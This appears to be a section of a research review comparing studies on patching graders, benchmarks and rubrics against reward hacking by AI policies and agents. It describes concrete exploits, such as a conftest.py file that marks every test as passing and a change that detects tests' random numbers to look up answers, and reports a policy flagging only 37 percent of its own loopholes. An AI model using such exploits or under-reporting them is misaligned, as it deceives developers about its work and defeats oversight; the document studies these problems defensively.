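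Human regulators have patched some of the same rules for decades. In the drug patent system, the model's first discoveries led to patches in roughly the historical order. The first patch resembled a 2003 law that limited how often patent suits could delay a generic drug. The next ones resembled limits on paying competitors to delay their products, a practice the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues describe this order as a tendency, and it may only reflect history the model learned in training.

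Training on patched rules may also make a policy better at finding loopholes elsewhere. Liu and colleagues took policies trained only on the real rules and tested them on the planted and invented systems. The best of these policies matched over 15 percentage points more of the patches than policies trained directly on those systems. Choosing the best of several saved versions exaggerates the gain, but the result suggests that repeated patching can make a policy better at searching and so put more exploits within its reach.

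### Benchmarks that held after three rounds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, got a more encouraging result with patches to code. They studied ten benchmarks for AI agents, each made up of tasks and a program that grades the agent's work. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws, and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks.

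SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from a real software project and then tests its repair. The tests run in the same container (a closed-off copy of the project) that holds the agent's files, and the grader accepts the results without checking them. An agent can change every result to a pass by adding a nine-line file called conftest.py, which the testing program loads automatically.

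Wang and colleagues had another coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then attacked the patched versions. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, were still highly hackable.

The researchers ran three rounds of patching and attack on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of hackable tasks fell in every round and ended below 10 percent on all four. It reached zero on WebArena, which tests website use, and on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

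According to Wang and colleagues, these benchmarks were better designed from the start because they kept the agent's environment separate from the grader and read the agent's output in a strict format. When an agent and its grader share a process or files, the agent can change its score in many ways. If developers delete conftest.py, for example, the agent may still be able to replace the testing program itself. Running the grader on a separate machine that receives only the agent's answers makes most of these exploits impossible at once. Wang and colleagues conclude that patching the code can't make up for a design that puts the agent and grader together.

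The explanation is convincing for exploits like conftest.py, but it fits the benchmarks less well. Wang and colleagues list poor isolation as a main flaw of SWE-bench Pro, yet it was one of the four where patches worked. OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified had the same main flaw, relying on output that the agent could influence, but patches worked only for OSWorld. Some of the difference may come from how well the coding agent happened to write each patch.

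The zeros also depend on BenchJack's abilities. Wang and colleagues ran both the attacker and the repairer on the same coding agent, Claude Code, so the two may have shared blind spots. They also chose the four benchmarks because the first patches had worked best there. BenchJack searched using a list of eight known types of flaw, and the experiment didn't involve training a policy. But BenchJack could read the grader's code, which a policy in training often can't, so it may have found exploits that a policy would take a very long time to reach.

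### Rubrics that lose less but still lose

Some work, such as a medical report, can't be graded by running tests. Instead, a judge model often checks it against a rubric, a weighted list of things an answer should contain or avoid. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write medical tasks with their rubrics and attacked each rubric before using it for training.

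The adversary, a model that never changes, reads the rubric and writes an answer that is as useless as possible but still scores well. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A rubric passes if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher, where 1 is full marks. Nearly 99 percent of the model-written tasks failed. A repair step then rewrites the task and rubric to favor the honest answer, and the adversary attacks again, for at most two rounds.

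The usual weakness was a criterion that an answer could meet just by naming a topic. In a task about collarbone injuries, for example, a poor answer earned full marks while a better one earned 0.47. The original rubric gave credit for mentioning why a missed displacement matters. The repaired rubric also required the answer to state that about 30 percent of these dislocations press on structures in the chest.

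In one run, the repair step rewrote 2,796 tasks before the policy trained on them. Over successive rewrites, the useless answer's average lead over the honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer came out ahead on 33 percent of the tasks, up from 0.1 percent, but by the required margin on only 22 percent.

Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because Dai and colleagues kept a rewrite only if a fresh attack achieved a smaller lead than the previous one. Attacks vary in quality, so a useless rewrite will sometimes face a weak attack and look like an improvement. The lead fell by 0.37 on average across the rewrites they kept, which is probably too much to be mostly luck, but the true reduction may be smaller.

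The researchers also repaired rubrics during training, when the policy's own answers revealed new exploits. They looked for answers that scored highest on the rubric but lost to a lower-scoring answer when a judge compared the two without seeing the rubric. After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 percent). The researchers then made a second and final repair.

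Suppose the adversary kept finding a new exploit after 84 percent of repairs. Then 71 percent of the rubrics would still be exploitable after two rounds, and 17 percent after ten. The share would fall below 5 percent after 18 rounds. In the model of patches that reveal further exploits, m would be 0.84, and each original exploit would lead to about six patches on average. However, Dai and colleagues measured this rate after only one repair. The rate might fall as the rubrics become more specific, or stay high if an adversary can always find something that a short list of criteria omits.

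The 84 percent figure and the fall from 0.43 to 0.01 come from different stages of the run, so they describe different rubrics. But both are consistent with a grader that almost always has another exploit, while the exploits yield less over time.

Some evidence suggests that the repairs helped. Dai and colleagues tested the trained policies on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. Adding the adversary to training with evolving tasks and rubrics raised the score from 0.506 to 0.533. The gain is small, but the physicians' rubrics were not used in training, so it could not have come just from exploiting the models' rubrics. On repaired tasks, the policy's average reward fell from 0.71 to 0.55, which suggests that the policy had received undeserved credit under the old rubrics, although a stricter rubric also lowers the score of honest work.

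Dai and colleagues also patched the instructions for writing rubrics. A model collected the exploits and turned them into drafting rules, such as a ban on criteria based on whether an answer "mentions" or "discusses" something. Such a rule could prevent a whole family of exploits in future rubrics, whereas an extra criterion for one task helps only that task.

### Repairs that did not work

Growth models assume that repairing a fault removes it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tests this assumption on the kind of task used to train coding policies. A policy earns reward if its change to a program passes the tests, so weak tests reward wrong changes. To find weak tests, Rajan had a model write changes that passed without solving the problem, then compared their behavior with the behavior of the project's own correct fix.

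Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 were each shown part of the correct fix for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 4 found a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in 22.4 percent of the tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8 percent, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same, so the increase came from the more capable attacker. Without part of the fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0 percent. A change that behaves differently isn't always wrong, and the rates with part of the fix visible fall to 8.2 and 21.8 percent if one counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

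Rajan then had a model write extra tests to block the known exploits. A good test accepts the correct fix and rejects the exploit. In one run, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. If the grader includes such a test, a policy that solves the problem correctly may receive no reward, so the patch can do more harm than the original fault.

Another model judged whether the repairs had worked. In the cleanest comparison, it counted 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only 1 was. The developers would have recorded one task as still open instead of seven. An earlier version of the audit relied on the judge and so wrongly reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

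Repairs were much more reliable when Rajan kept only tests that had passed both checks. In a public set of training data for coding agents, Rajan found 324 wrong changes that had earned reward and obtained a working test for 290 of them. One change detected the tests' random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. A test that rejects this change is a real repair, but it may not reject a different wrong change.

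Even a large manual repair effort can leave many exploits. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, in which they repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23 of them. In one task, the program had to reject untrusted arguments, and the hack rejected only the two that the tests used. Rajan didn't report results for the same attack on the first version, so we can't tell from the 23 percent how much the repair helped.

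Wang and colleagues had brought SWE-bench Pro below 10 percent with their own patches to the first version, but their result isn't directly comparable with Rajan's because the attacks differ. BenchJack looks for ways to avoid the tasks, often with one exploit that works on every task, while Rajan's attacker writes a separate wrong solution for each task. Isolating the grader can stop an agent from changing its test results, but it doesn't help if the tests accept a wrong answer.

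Rajan also found faults in graders that attackers had missed. An automated red team scored zero on all 61 tasks it completed from Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. Rajan then damaged correct outputs for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as changing their scale or deleting values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so a table could pass without the locations of the optimum.

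Another study that Rajan cites supports the more hopeful result from BenchJack. In it, one model attacked Terminal-Bench's graders in an isolated environment while another repaired them. Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking the benchmark fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent.

### Patching during full-scale training

Developers of large models have to deal with exploits during expensive training runs. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a run in which the company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model. The tasks included coding, office work, vision and cybersecurity. Xiaomi used several layers of defense against reward hacking, which it presents as necessary for stable training at this scale.

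For every update, the policy made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts. If every attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of finding an exploit, one would appear about once in 40 updates, compared with once in 1,000 in the earlier example with smaller batches. Large batches therefore make rarer exploits reachable even if the policy is no more capable. Developers can also notice an exploit earlier if they inspect enough of the attempts.

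Xiaomi's training program discards a group of 16 attempts if they all pass or all fail, because such a group gives the policy nothing to learn from. This may make late patches less effective. Suppose a policy uses the same exploit in every attempt at a task. After a patch, all 16 attempts fail, so the program discards them. The policy will keep trying the exploit on that task until training on other tasks discourages it or one of the attempts happens to succeed honestly. Developers can avoid this problem by patching the exploit while it is still rare.

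Xiaomi also had an agent compare attempts at the same task, so that better solutions could earn more reward than others that passed the same tests. Grading accounted for 12.7 percent of the run's computing cost. A grader like this can favor an honest solution over an exploit that passes the tests, even if nobody has patched the exploit, but a policy may also learn to exploit the agent's judgment.

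The run seems to have taught the model real skills. Its score on DeepSWE, a separate test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training. Rajan checked 1,344 passing solutions to DeepSWE from five leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong. That count is a lower bound and may not apply to Xiaomi's model, but it suggests that most of the 14-point gain probably didn't come from hacking. Developers may still have been finding and patching new exploits as the score rose, so the gain doesn't show that exploits were running out.

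Developers can also leave the grader unpatched and penalize the hacks that a monitor detects, but this can teach the policy to hack in ways that are harder to detect.

Asking the policy to report its own exploits is a poor substitute for outside checks. When Liu and colleagues had their policy review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitable, so patching only those would have left the rest open. The policy usually flagged loopholes that raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but often missed those that depended on an unclear procedure or on how several rules interact.

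### Why the studies disagree

The experiments used different searchers, patches, numbers of rounds and measures of success:

| Study | Searcher | What the patches changed | Rounds of repair | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A policy in training | Written rules, with the same payoffs | Up to 100 | Best scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing |
| Wang and colleagues | A coding agent that could read the grader's code | The benchmark's code | 3 on four benchmarks, 1 on the rest | Hackable tasks fell below 10% on the four |
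| Dai and colleagues | A fixed model that could read the rubric | The rubric, and sometimes the task | Up to 2 | A new exploit in 84% of cases after one repair |
| Rajan | Fixed models, usually with part of the correct fix | The tests | 1 | 1 of 7 claimed repairs worked |

These results don't contradict one another, because each experiment tested something different. SocioHack and BenchJack used different searchers, patches and numbers of rounds, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

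BenchJack provides the best evidence that the design of the grader matters. Wang and colleagues used the same attacker and repairer on all ten benchmarks, and one round of patches made a large difference on some and very little on others. They did not assign the grader designs at random, but the mechanism behind at least part of this variation is clear enough.

The number of exploits found also depends on the model searching for them. On SocioHack's real rules, the trained model matched more amendments than the untrained one, although both saw a growing list of patches. In Rajan's audit, a newer model hacked more than twice as many tasks as an older one with the same tests. So even if a fixed attacker stops finding exploits, the count could rise again if developers train a policy against the same grader or switch to a better attacker.

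Whether patching appears to succeed can also depend on the measure. Judged by the number of exploits, neither SocioHack nor the rubric repairs converged, but both made real progress in reducing the exploits' value. Value is the better measure for a developer who only needs honest work to score best, provided the remaining exploits are harmless. A coding policy that breaks into another company's server is a serious problem even if the reward is small.

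More rounds would probably not have settled the disagreement. SocioHack's 100 rounds left its payoffs unchanged, so another 100 might have produced mostly new wordings of old exploits. BenchJack reached zero in three rounds on two benchmarks, and more rounds with the same attacker would add little. A more informative experiment, which none of these four studies ran, would combine the two approaches. Developers would isolate the grader and patch it until an attacker like BenchJack found nothing, then train a policy against it for a long time and count the new exploits per thousand attempts.
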